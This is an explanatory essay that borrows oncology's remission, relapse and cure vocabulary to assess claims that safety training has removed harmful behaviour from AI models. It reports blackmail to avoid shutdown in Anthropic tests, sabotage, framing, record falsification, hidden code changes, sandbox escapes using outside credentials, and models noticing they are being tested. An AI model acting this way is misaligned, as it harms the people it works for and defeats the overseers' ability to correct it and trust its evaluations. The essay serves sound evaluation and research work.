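# Claiming that a harmful model behaviour has been removed: remission, relapse and "no evidence of disease" as a guide to testing, wording and follow-up

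## What remission, relapse and "no evidence of disease" mean, and how a behaviour is trained out of a model

A removal claim is a developer's statement that further training has rid an AI model of a harmful behaviour. Outsiders have trouble judging such claims because some behaviours return when someone rewords a request or trains the model again. Oncologists have a similar reporting problem, because treatment can remove every visible sign of a tumour while a few cancer cells survive. They therefore distinguish partial remission, complete remission, "no evidence of disease" and cure. Using these terms for AI models is a proposal, not an established standard, and how much it helps is an open question.

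Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests, the model acts on its own in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic then changed its safety training, the part of training that aims to prevent harmful behaviour, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same evaluation.

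After that zero, heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, a news report from May 2026, described the problem as "now considered solved". Anthropic wrote more cautiously that its auditing could not yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Haiku 4.5 was the first model in the run of perfect scores, but its output during the tests often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic left the full results out of the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, for that reason. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said it did not trust the suite to represent real extreme situations. A later study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog tried other simulated deployments and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

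The most modest way to describe the zero is as suppression, which means a measured fall in the target behaviour (the specific harmful behaviour that the training aimed at), whether or not its cause is gone. Removal is a stronger claim, that the model no longer contains whatever produced the behaviour. "Solved" seems to imply both removal and that the behaviour will not return. The test result directly supports the claim of suppression. Oncologists developed their vocabulary for questions like whether such a result also supports either of the stronger claims.

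### What oncologists mean by the words

Remission means that the signs and symptoms of a cancer have diminished. The National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis* divides it into partial and complete remission. In a partial remission, the cancer shrinks but does not disappear, according to the American Cancer Society's *Can Cancer Be Cured?* In a complete remission, all signs and symptoms disappear and no test finds cancer cells. The Merck Manuals' *Defining Response to Cancer Treatment* gives the usual threshold for a partial response as a reduction of more than half. A remission may last weeks or years, and treatment sometimes continues throughout it.

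"No evidence of disease", or NED, describes a test result, so disease may still be present. The National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, which the French medical catalogue CISMeF reproduces under *No Evidence of Disease*, defines it this way: "Diagnostic tests fail to detect presence of disease." The institute's dictionary defines *residual disease* as cancer cells that remain after attempts to remove the cancer. For some blood cancers, laboratories can now look for *minimal residual disease* at levels as low as one cancer cell among a million normal ones.

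The same dictionary defines a *relapse* as the return of a disease or its signs after a period of improvement, so a cancer that never responded to treatment has not relapsed. The entry for *recurrence* adds that the cancer usually comes back after a period when it could not be detected, and may return in the original place or elsewhere in the body. Neither definition covers where the disease was in the meantime. A recurrence may well grow from cells that were there all along but that the tests could not detect.

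Clinicians use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *What Does Cancer Remission, Recurrence & Cure Mean?* treats remission, complete remission and NED as synonyms and tells patients that "cure" is "not a medical term", but the professional edition of the Merck Manuals lists cure first in its table. Rimini Breakstone, the oncologist who wrote Brown University Health's *Cancer Terms*, uses "remission" when a scan is clear and the cancer can reasonably be expected to stay away, so the word includes a forecast. Allegra Matook, a physician assistant whose views appear in *Remission, No Evidence of Disease, and Cancer-Free* (2025), avoids "remission" because patients may take it to mean that the cancer cannot return. Some of Matook's colleagues elsewhere say "remission" as soon as the tests come back clear, and others wait years.

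"Cancer-free" is an even looser term. Phat Le, the oncologist in MD Anderson's *Remission, cancer-free, no evidence of disease* (2021), points out that nobody can measure it, so the speaker is expressing a belief that no cancer remains anywhere. NED seems to cause the least disagreement of these terms, probably because it makes the weakest claim.

Clinicians also disagree about the five-year convention, by which a patient who has stayed in complete remission for five years counts as cured. Breakstone follows it, reasoning that surveillance after that point is very unlikely to find anything. The National Cancer Institute reports that some doctors follow it, but holds that the most a doctor can say is that there are "no signs of cancer at this time". *Clinicians’ and Patients’ Perceptions and Use of the Word “Cured”* (Tralongo, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) reports an Italian survey of 224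 clinicians and 249 patients. Only about a fifth of oncologists and of patients accepted the five-year mark, and the share was lower among surgeons and radiotherapists. Most respondents in every group wanted a period that depends on the type of cancer. The paper cites an earlier American survey in which three quarters of 180 oncologists were hesitant to say "cured" at all.

### Two meanings of cure

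Part of the trouble is that "cure" has one meaning for a patient and another for a group of patients.

For a single patient, cure means, in the words of *Curability of metastatic cancer*, a 2025 survey of oncologists, "complete eradication of malignancy", with no possibility of recurrence. This is all-or-nothing, and nobody can check it directly. *Defining and modeling 'cure' in early-stage melanoma*, a 2026 review, notes that claims of eradication are seldom measurable because undetectable malignant cells may survive treatment. On the strictest definition, a doctor can confirm that a patient was cured only after the patient has died of something else.

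The statistical meaning of cure avoids this problem by describing a group of patients rather than an individual. Easson and Russell proposed it in the *British Medical Journal* in 1963, in a passage that *Defining cure in multiple myeloma* quotes. They said one can speak of cure when, "probably a decade or two" after treatment for a given cancer, the disease-free survivors have a yearly death rate from all causes similar to that of people of the same sex and age in the general population. Frei and Gehan added in 1971 that the survivors should also be free of continuing illness from the disease or its treatment. Two thirds of the papers that used the word "cure" in 2012 did not meet this standard.

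Epidemiologists call the gap between the two death rates excess mortality. They use it to derive the cure fraction, which is the proportion of patients whose mortality matches that of the general population, and the time to cure, which is the number of years from diagnosis until the excess becomes negligible.

The Siracusa charter, a statement from a 2014 meeting of clinicians, epidemiologists and patients in Sicily, was an attempt to bring this standard into conversations with patients. Tralongo, Dal Maso and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the word “cured” for cancer patients*, allow the word only when a patient's life expectancy equals that of the general population of the same sex and age. They add that doctors should never use it for some cancers, because the stage is too advanced, the cure rate too low or the risk of recurrence too high. The charter refers to "a cancer patient", but life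 expectancy is calculated for groups, so the definition applies a statistical standard to an individual. Patients may not understand the word that way. In the later Italian survey, clinicians mostly preferred the equal-risk definition, while about a third of patients took "cured" to mean complete remission.

The statistical meaning also shows why a single waiting period doesn't suit every cancer. *Prognosis and cure of long‐term cancer survivors*, a 2019 study of Italian patients, found that excess mortality disappeared in under ten years for melanoma and cancers of the testis, thyroid and colon, but lasted more than fifteen years for breast and prostate cancer. A five-year wait is ample for testicular germ-cell tumours, because most relapses come within two years of treatment, but it is much too short for breast cancer.

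A group can meet the statistical standard while its members are still in danger from the original disease. *Long-term survival experience of female patients with genital cancer*, a British study from 1988, found that long-term survivors died at close to the normal rate overall but were much more likely than other women to die of their original cancer. A modest number of extra deaths from one cause can be hard to detect in the total from all causes. For pancreatic cancer, *Treating a systemic disease as a local one* (2026) reports cure fractions of roughly 20% to 25% among patients whose tumours surgeons had removed. In one five-year analysis of such patients, 27% were alive but only 11% were alive and free of recurrence.

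The comparison group can also be a poor match for the patients. *On estimating the time to statistical cure* (2020) points out that researchers usually match patients to the general population only on things like age, gender and calendar year. If doctors give a treatment mainly to fitter patients, the survivors may reach the average death rate while still dying at a higher rate than equally fit people who never had cancer.

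A developer who says a behaviour is gone from one model is making an individual claim, which has the same problem of proof. A statistical claim would require many models that had received the same treatment, a long period of observation, and comparison models that had never shown the behaviour.

### Weights, prompts and training

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. This computation is governed by numbers called weights, and a model usually has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which do not change during ordinary use.

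The prompt is the text the model receives when somebody uses it. It often begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's messages, such as a role to play or a goal to pursue. The same weights can produce very different behaviour under different prompts, so a test result shows only how those weights behaved with the prompts the tester tried.

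Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of data. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with good responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Safety training uses either or both methods to make harmful behaviour less likely.

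Researchers study treatments under controlled conditions by building model organisms, models they deliberately train to misbehave in a particular way. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built one that cheats. They trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which included a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named option E. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer, and the training responses gave that answer.

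They then tried to train the cheating out. For supervised fine-tuning, they took 1,000 new questions with hints and paired each with sound reasoning and the true answer. For reinforcement learning, they had the model write four responses to each question, scored each response +1 for the true answer or −1 for the planted one, and favoured responses that scored above their group's average. To measure the cheating, they took the questions a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often the hint made it switch to the planted answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate was 70.3% before this training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 5.9% and reinforcement learning to 6.6%.

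By analogy that is a partial remission, though an odd one, because the original model followed the hint 26.1% of the time before it was taught to cheat. Treatment can also fail and do damage. After the same reinforcement learning, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, still cheated 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

Their second organism shows emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model only on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested expired medications. The researchers could target the hints when treating the cheating model, but the second organism had no such cue, so they had to use general safety data instead.

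Anthropic's blackmail problem arose unintentionally. The company now thinks that the behaviour came largely from the first stage of training, and that its later safety training, mostly on chat conversations, failed to discourage it in models that act on their own. When researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of a model declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values, it fell to 3%. Training on a much smaller and different set of data, in which the model advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

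The second route seems to give better evidence that the change reaches beyond the test. Anthropic's experience with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests why. After training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, its blackmail rate was near zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training, a difference the blackmail score alone would not have shown.

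### From tumours to behaviour rates

The table sets out the proposed translation.

| In oncology | Proposed counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Tumour burden (the amount of cancer in the body) | Rate of the target behaviour on a defined set of prompts |
| Scan or blood test | Test set, with a grader that counts the behaviour |
| Treatment | Safety training |
| Partial remission | A substantially lower rate that tests can still detect |
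| Complete remission | No instance on the specified tests |
| No evidence of disease | A dated statement that the tests done on a named model version found nothing |
| Residual disease | A remaining tendency below the detection limit, the lowest rate that a test would probably reveal |
| Relapse | Return of the same behaviour after remission |
| Cure | A claim that the behaviour will not return |

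The proposal separates complete remission from NED, although Memorial Sloan Kettering and many clinicians do not. It makes the distinction because developers often replace and retrain models, so a clean result needs a date and a model version. Clinicians already use NED for a finding at a particular visit.

The comparison in the first row is the loosest. A tumour has a size whether or not anybody scans it, but a behaviour rate is defined only for a particular set of prompts, and the same weights could score zero on one set and far higher on another. Relapse also differs, because cancer cells can multiply between two scans without anyone doing anything, whereas the weights of a released model change only if somebody trains it. If a behaviour reappears in a model, either something has changed (the prompts, the tools and surroundings, or the weights) or the behaviour was there at a low rate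 and the earlier tests missed it.

### Earlier medical frameworks for AI models

The most developed attempt to describe AI models in medical terms is Jihoon Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026). Jeong, a medical doctor at a South Korean research institute, lays out fifteen subdisciplines, from model anatomy to model epidemiology. He compares tests of ability to diagnostic tests, model organisms to experimental pathology, and full fine-tuning to chemotherapy, which is effective but affects the whole system. The chemotherapy comparison is a fair description of what happened to Qwen3-4B.

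Jeong argues that this is more than an analogy because a physician cannot see a patient's liver and an engineer cannot see why a model makes things up. Both must therefore use outward signs to choose tests, use the results to reach a diagnosis and choose a treatment, and then keep watch. This is a persuasive argument for that order of work, but it does not show that a treated behaviour returns in the way a tumour does, because physicians and engineers can face the same limits on what they can observe while studying very different things. Jeong acknowledges, "The therapeutic framework is entirely theoretical."

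The experiments behind *Model Medicine* included an economic simulation with 720 agents. Agents running on the model Mistral survived 95% of the time when their instructions cast them as citizens, but only 15% when the instructions cast them as merchants. This is further reason to treat a behaviour rate as the product of both weights and prompts, though it doesn't show whether training lasts.

A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), adapts the medical case report into a thirteen-section form for documenting a model's bad behaviour. The form covers treatment, prognosis and a follow-up plan but has no section for grading how well a treatment worked. Jeong applies it to twenty cases and calls the resulting classification a working hypothesis. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

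Others have borrowed from other branches of medicine. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) compares repairing a faulty AI system to psychoanalysis and uses "relapse prevention" for the safeguards and scheduled checks that stay in place afterwards. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) starts from two decades of clinical work with sexual offenders, some of whom learned to speak fluently about their victims and improved their risk scores while their behaviour stayed the same. The parallel is a reason for caution about assessments, because a treatment may teach exactly what the assessment rewards. A forum post, *Is suppressing AI anti-patterns making them more dangerous?*, comes closest to the idea of residual disease. It argues that safety training leaves the underlying pattern in the weights and that "dormant is not the same as absent". That distinction is sound, but the post also asserts that the pattern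 *must* survive, which would have to be shown case by case.

One search of preprints and one of the wider web found no earlier use of "remission" or "no evidence of disease" for claims about AI safety, but two searches are not many, and an earlier use may exist. He and colleagues, whose experiments come closest to the clinical situation, write of suppression, durability and "reactivation". Those words describe the treatment, how long it holds and the return of the behaviour, but not the condition of a model that has just passed its tests and might still relapse, which the oncological terms would name.

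## Defining the behaviour, taking a baseline and grading the response

Calling a result a partial remission requires measuring before and after treatment and applying a rule to the difference. In drug trials for solid tumours, the rule usually comes from the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours (RECIST), whose current version, 1.1, dates from 2009. Its grades use the word "response" where the previous section used "remission".

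### How RECIST works

A radiologist scans the patient in the four weeks before treatment begins, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European practice recommendations. The radiologist picks up to five target lesions (areas of tumour) from this baseline scan, with no more than two in the same organ. Each must be at least 10 mm across, with edges clear enough to measure. The sum of the target lesions' diameters represents the patient's tumour burden, as Fournier, de Geus-Oei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Twenty Years On*. The radiologist also lists the remaining lesions, but records only whether they are present, absent or clearly worse. Further scans usually follow every six to eight weeks, according to *Incorporating lesion-to-lesion heterogeneity into early oncology decision making*.

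For a partial response, the sum must fall at least 30% below the baseline. For progression, it must rise at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, above the smallest sum so far. If a patient's sum goes from 100 mm to 40 mm and then to 50 mm, the disease has progressed, even though the sum is half the baseline. A patient who meets neither threshold has stable disease. For a complete response, every lesion must disappear, except that lymph nodes, which are a normal part of the body, only have to shrink below 10 mm. *Circulating tumor DNA in molecular assessment feasibly predicts early progression* points out that the sum can therefore be above zero in a complete response.

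A clear worsening of the unmeasured (non-target) lesions also counts as progression, as does any new lesion, however much the target lesions have shrunk. Good evidence supports this strictness. In data on more than 3,700 patients from 13 trials, which Fournier and colleagues cite, new lesions and worsening non-target lesions had the strongest link with shorter survival, and growth in the target lesions added less. A false alarm has serious consequences under such a rule, and *Research advances in evaluation methods for neoadjuvant therapy of tumors* describes version 1.1 as more cautious than its predecessor about new lesions.

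The first version of RECIST also required radiologists to confirm every response four weeks later. Version 1.1 keeps that requirement only for non-randomised trials in which response is the main outcome, according to *Defining Clinical Response Criteria and Early Response Criteria for Precision Oncology*. This is presumably because the comparison group in a randomised trial is subject to the same measurement errors as the treated group.

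### Where the thresholds come from

The 30% threshold goes back to an experiment with wooden spheres. In 1976, Moertel and Hanley hid spheres under padding and had 16 observers measure them by touch, multiplying two diameters to get a size. The measured sizes of identical spheres differed by at least 25% in a quarter of the measurements, but by at least 50% in only 6.8%, according to *Response assessment after induction chemotherapy for head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*. So a 25% fall could easily be a measurement error, but a 50% fall seldom would be. Moertel and Hanley wanted to know what difference could be "confidently considered a change", not to predict how patients would fare. They also proposed a 25% rise as the mark of progression, but had no real justification for it.

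The World Health Organization adopted both figures in 1979. RECIST, which replaced them in 2000, uses one diameter instead of two. When a sphere's diameter shrinks by 30%, the product of two diameters falls to 49% of its original value (0.7 × 0.7), so the new threshold for a response was nearly the same as the old one. The Merck Manuals' figure of more than half probably reflects the older measure. The threshold for progression did change, because a 20% increase in diameter is a 44% increase in the product.

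With modern scans, the sum of diameters varies by about 10% in either direction when one radiologist repeats the measurement, and by about 20% between radiologists. A 30% fall is outside that range, but a 20% rise is at its edge. *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability* notes that a one-millimetre difference between two readers can separate stable disease from progression.

Choosing which lesions to measure can matter even more than measuring them. Smesseim, Bucho and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)*, describe a study of 41 breast cancer patients. The readers agreed on the response in 19 of the 25 cases where they had chosen the same target lesions, but in only 3 of the 16 where they had chosen different ones.

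The thresholds thus served to distinguish change from error, and evidence relating them to survival came later. In a pooled analysis of over 23,000 patients, tumour shrinkage was associated with a lower risk of death. Fournier and colleagues caution that this relationship holds for groups and may not hold for an individual patient. Developers have no comparable pool of treated models with known outcomes, so for now a model's grade can only describe a change in a test score.

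### The same steps for a model

Before treatment, testers should write down what counts as the behaviour and which prompts will test for it, just as oncologists choose target lesions. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as a model that drafts a blackmail threat and then decides not to send it. Anthropic averaged the results of three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such an average can fall while the result for one kind of scenario rises, so it's better to report each result as well.

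Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how much test results depend on the choice of prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-8B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems and then gave it harmful requests from several published collections. Its rate of harmful answers ended up well below the original rate on one collection and above it on another. A developer who chose the collection after seeing the results could report either a decrease or an increase.

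The grader, usually another model, also makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses and misses a share *m* of harmful ones. If the true rate of the behaviour is *p*, the reported rate *r* will be

*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, so that *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

If a grader wrongly flags 2% of responses that don't show the behaviour (*f*) and misses 10% of those that do (*m*), a reported rate of 22% corresponds to a true rate of 22.7%. A reported 3% corresponds to a true rate of only 1.1%, and about two thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms. The same grader can be adequate for the baseline but poor for the result after treatment. Testers can estimate both error rates by having people label a sample of responses, and they should do so again after treatment because the model may now write differently.

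The baseline should come from the exact version of the model about to be treated, with the same prompts and grader. Rates can differ widely between models. In Anthropic's tests, one experimental model started at a blackmail rate of 65%, well below Claude Opus 4's and well above Claude Sonnet 4's average across the three kinds of scenario. Changing a name in the prompt can also affect the result. In a variant of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The models Anthropic used for the experiments had finished their first stage of training before the company published the scenarios, so that training could not have included material about the test.

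A tester also needs to know how often an ordinary comparison model shows the behaviour, just as a radiologist needs to know the normal size of a lymph node. The model that He and colleagues taught to cheat had sometimes followed the hints before that training, so a return to normal would not have meant a rate of zero. The comparison can show whether treatment has brought a model back to normal. But an ordinary model's misbehaviour, unlike a normal lymph node, is harmful, so somebody still has to decide whether the normal rate is acceptable.

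Testers can set a threshold by repeating the sphere experiment. They run the whole test several times on the untreated model, with fresh prompts of the same kind, and see how far the results differ. Some of that variation is chance. For a rate *p* measured over *n* runs, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A fall from 22% to 15% would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points with 100 runs before and 100 after, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

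Borrowing the 30% threshold would be a mistake, because it applies to a tumour's diameter. A tumour that shrinks by 30% in every direction loses about 66% of its volume. A behaviour rate is a count of events, so it is more like a volume than a diameter, and a 30% fall in it is a much smaller reduction. A threshold between a half and two thirds would be closer to what oncologists mean by a partial response, provided that it also exceeds the noise.

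Confirming a response is easier with a model than with a patient, because testers can run a second set of prompts the same day. Applying the rule about new lesions takes more preparation. If a treated model stops blackmailing people but starts falsifying records, the falsification should count against the treatment regardless of the blackmail score. But testers can only call the falsification new if they looked for it before treatment, so the baseline has to cover a range of other harmful behaviours, even if only lightly.

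### Grading Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 suit this kind of grading because they include a baseline, several treatments and a separate, wider audit. The first treatment used about 10,000 transcripts in which the model was tempted to misbehave but did not. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers got the better-reasoned responses that brought the rate down to about 3% by instructing the model to think about its ethics while it wrote them. They removed those instructions before training. Only the model's explanations changed in these examples, and its actions were no better than before. A training set roughly three times as large reduced the rate to about 1%.

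Anthropic's "difficult advice" conversations, in which the model advises a user, needed only 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to match the result of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Most of the benefit came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step the rate was 19%, little better than no treatment.

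| Treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate on the test | Fall from baseline | Grade on the test | Wider audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – | Baseline | – |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 15% | 32% | No remission | No improvement |
| The same, with better reasoning | about 3% | 86% | Partial remission | No improvement |
| The same, with a larger set | about 1% | 95% | Partial remission | No improvement |
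| Difficult advice | about 1% | 95% | Partial remission | Improved |

The grades are the same whether the threshold is a half or two thirds. Under RECIST's 30% threshold, the first treatment would have just qualified as a partial response, although Anthropic called the effect minor. None of the results counts as a complete remission. Anthropic describes the difficult-advice result as "zero" in its introduction, but the detailed figures imply about 1%. Differences at rates this low are hard to interpret, because Anthropic found that 1% and 2% were within each other's error bars.

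The last column matters most. The audit was an automated assessment of a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the test score without lowering misalignment on this audit. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but does little to reduce it. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the same audit.

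RECIST partly addresses this problem. A patient whose target lesions have all vanished is still not in complete response if other lesions persist. Likewise, a model that scores zero on the main test but has not improved on the audit would be in partial remission at most. But RECIST works best when the treatment reaches the whole body, so that the target lesions are a fair sample of the rest. Fournier and colleagues list focal therapies, which act on a chosen site, among the treatments whose effects RECIST may fail to document correctly. Training a model on scenarios similar to the test is like aiming a focal therapy at the lesions the radiologist will measure.

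Anthropic thinks it sensible to train directly on a problem when the problem is narrow, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but the blackmail test was supposed to stand for a much wider failing. Whether the training was appropriate thus depends on how the developer defined the target behaviour, which is a good reason to write the definition down before the results arrive.

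Anthropic also checked whether improvements of this kind last through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One received only general fine-tuning. The other three trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and two of those then trained on carefully written conversations about harmlessness or about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The advantage from the documents and conversations lasted, and Anthropic reports that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

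This is encouraging, but the researchers chose reinforcement-learning tasks that target harmlessness, the kind most likely to reduce misbehaviour further. The result is like a remission that lasts while the patient is still taking the medicine. It is weak evidence of whether the improvement would last through later training for another purpose.

### A low score from a damaged model

A treatment can lower a harm score by damaging the model. For example, a model that answers every request with the letter C will not blackmail anyone or explain how to make a poison, so a sensible grader would give it a harm rate of zero.

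Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned Qwen-4B, another small open-weight model, on multiple-choice science questions. It too began to answer safety questions with single letters, but their automated grader made the opposite mistake and marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The reported harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the version that was best at the science questions. A better grader would probably have reported a rate near zero, but that would not have been a remission, because the model had lost the ability to give the kind of answer the test was designed to judge. For the same reason, the rise to 48.7% did not show that the model had become more prone to harmful behaviour.

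They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference language model, and high values suggest incoherence. It does not detect subtler losses, so they also report accuracy on the task they trained the model to do. Their results for SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety, show why harm rates should be read alongside accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics gave Llama-8B 68.5% accuracy and a harm rate of 6.9%. The SafeLoRA version with the lowest harm rate, 2.5%, had only 49.7% accuracy, so it lost most of what the model had gained from the training. Another SafeLoRA version kept 67.8% accuracy with a harm rate of 3.2%, but choosing by harm rate alone would have ruled it out.

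Oncologists have a similar concern, so Frei and Gehan's standard for cure left out survivors whom the treatment had made ill. For a model that acts on its own, the simplest check is whether it can still complete the legitimate work in the test scenario, such as reading and answering the emails.

### Two models are not one patient

The other error is to treat successive models as a single patient. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit which files and systems a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*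 (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

The 92% fall does not measure a response to treatment because it compares two different models. An oncologist would not record a response because a patient's younger sister had a smaller tumour. The comparison is still useful to customers, since one who switches from the older model to the newer one gets a model that breaks out less often in this test. The fall is easy to mistake for an excellent partial remission because the models share a name and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins by saying that the company has "upgraded" its models. But there was a Mythos 5.1 in between, and the newest version also differs in its abilities. Any of the changes between the versions could have affected the rate, including ones that had nothing to do with safety.

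Anthropic's best-known result has the same weakness, because the zeros since Haiku 4.5 come from different models than the high blackmail rate did. The smaller fall within Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence that a treatment worked, because the researchers started from one model and knew what they had added. A developer could grade a treatment inside a full training run by training two copies from the same starting point, one without the treatment, and giving both the same tests.

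## Working out what a clean test result supports

If a treatment brings the rate on a test to zero, the grade is complete remission, which doesn't show the lowest rate the test could have detected. In leukaemia, that number helps to predict which patients will relapse.

### Remission under the microscope

To check for acute leukaemia, a pathologist examines bone marrow under a microscope. By convention, remission requires that fewer than 5% of the marrow cells are blasts, the immature cells that accumulate in this disease. Healthy marrow also contains a few blasts, which look much like leukaemic ones, so a patient can meet the standard while billions of leukaemia cells survive.

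Tests for minimal residual disease look for features that only the leukaemia cells have. Flow cytometry identifies these cells by the proteins they carry, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies stretches of their DNA until there is enough to detect. Either method can typically find one leukaemia cell among 10,000 normal ones, and some newer methods can find leukaemia cells that are even rarer.

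Patients whose leukaemia is no longer visible under the microscope do much worse if other tests still detect residual disease. *Influence of pre-transplant minimal residual disease on prognosis after Allo-SCT*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), covers patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia who were about to receive donor stem cells. In eight European studies, patients with residual disease before the transplant had relapses, deaths and other treatment failures at nearly five times the rate of patients without it (hazard ratio 4.77, 95% confidence interval 3.31 to 6.87). The ratio was similar in studies that adjusted for other risk factors (4.56) and in those that did not (5.18), so those factors probably don't explain the difference. Zhang and Jang (2021), in *Association of minimal residual disease with clinical outcomes*, also linked residual disease to worse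 outcomes among 3,289 patients with a genetic subtype of the disease.

The evidence from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, is even more direct. *Comparison of Minimal Residual Disease Detection* summarises an analysis in which Munshi and colleagues pooled 21 studies and looked separately at patients already in complete response, who had all passed the standard tests. Those with a negative residual-disease test died at 0.47 times the rate of those with a positive one, and their disease progressed at 0.44 times the rate.

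A negative result also seems to reflect how well the treatment worked, not only which patients would have done well anyway. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised trials with 15,304 myeloma patients. Treatments that produced more negative results also tended to lengthen survival, but the association was not statistically significant in patients whose disease had relapsed or resisted earlier treatment.

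Model testers can state a detection limit beside the result, as doctors do, but they can't yet use the result to predict relapse because they lack records of how models fared after treatment. A larger clean test shows that the behaviour is rarer now, but it is unknown whether the behaviour is also less likely to return.

### What zero in 800 rules out

A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce different answers. Testers therefore ask each question many times. Suppose they ask eight questions 100 times each and find no instance of the target behaviour in the 800 answers.

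If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one answer is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a high enough rate, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention draws the line at 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

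Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. For 800 samples, it is about 0.37%.

So "0 out of 800" rules out rates above 0.37% at the 95% confidence level, but is compatible with any lower rate. At 0.37%, a million similar requests would produce about 3,700 instances. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 instances per million requests, the testers would need about 30,000 independent samples. Even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

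Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 0.11%, or roughly one run in 900.

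Independence is a strong assumption here, because the model may give much the same answer all 100 times it is asked a question. If each question triggers the behaviour either nearly every time or nearly never, the repeats add almost nothing and the test has only eight independent trials. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. The 0.37% figure still holds for the average rate on those eight questions, but for the wider range of requests they represent, the developer may have ruled out only rates above 31%.

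Most tests will fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent samples as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 100 answers per question, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 800 samples to about 73, and the bound rises to 4%. The awkward part is that 800 clean answers provide no way to estimate the correlation, because they are all the same. Testers have to take it from the baseline, when the behaviour was still common enough to vary from question to question, and hope that treatment did not change it much.

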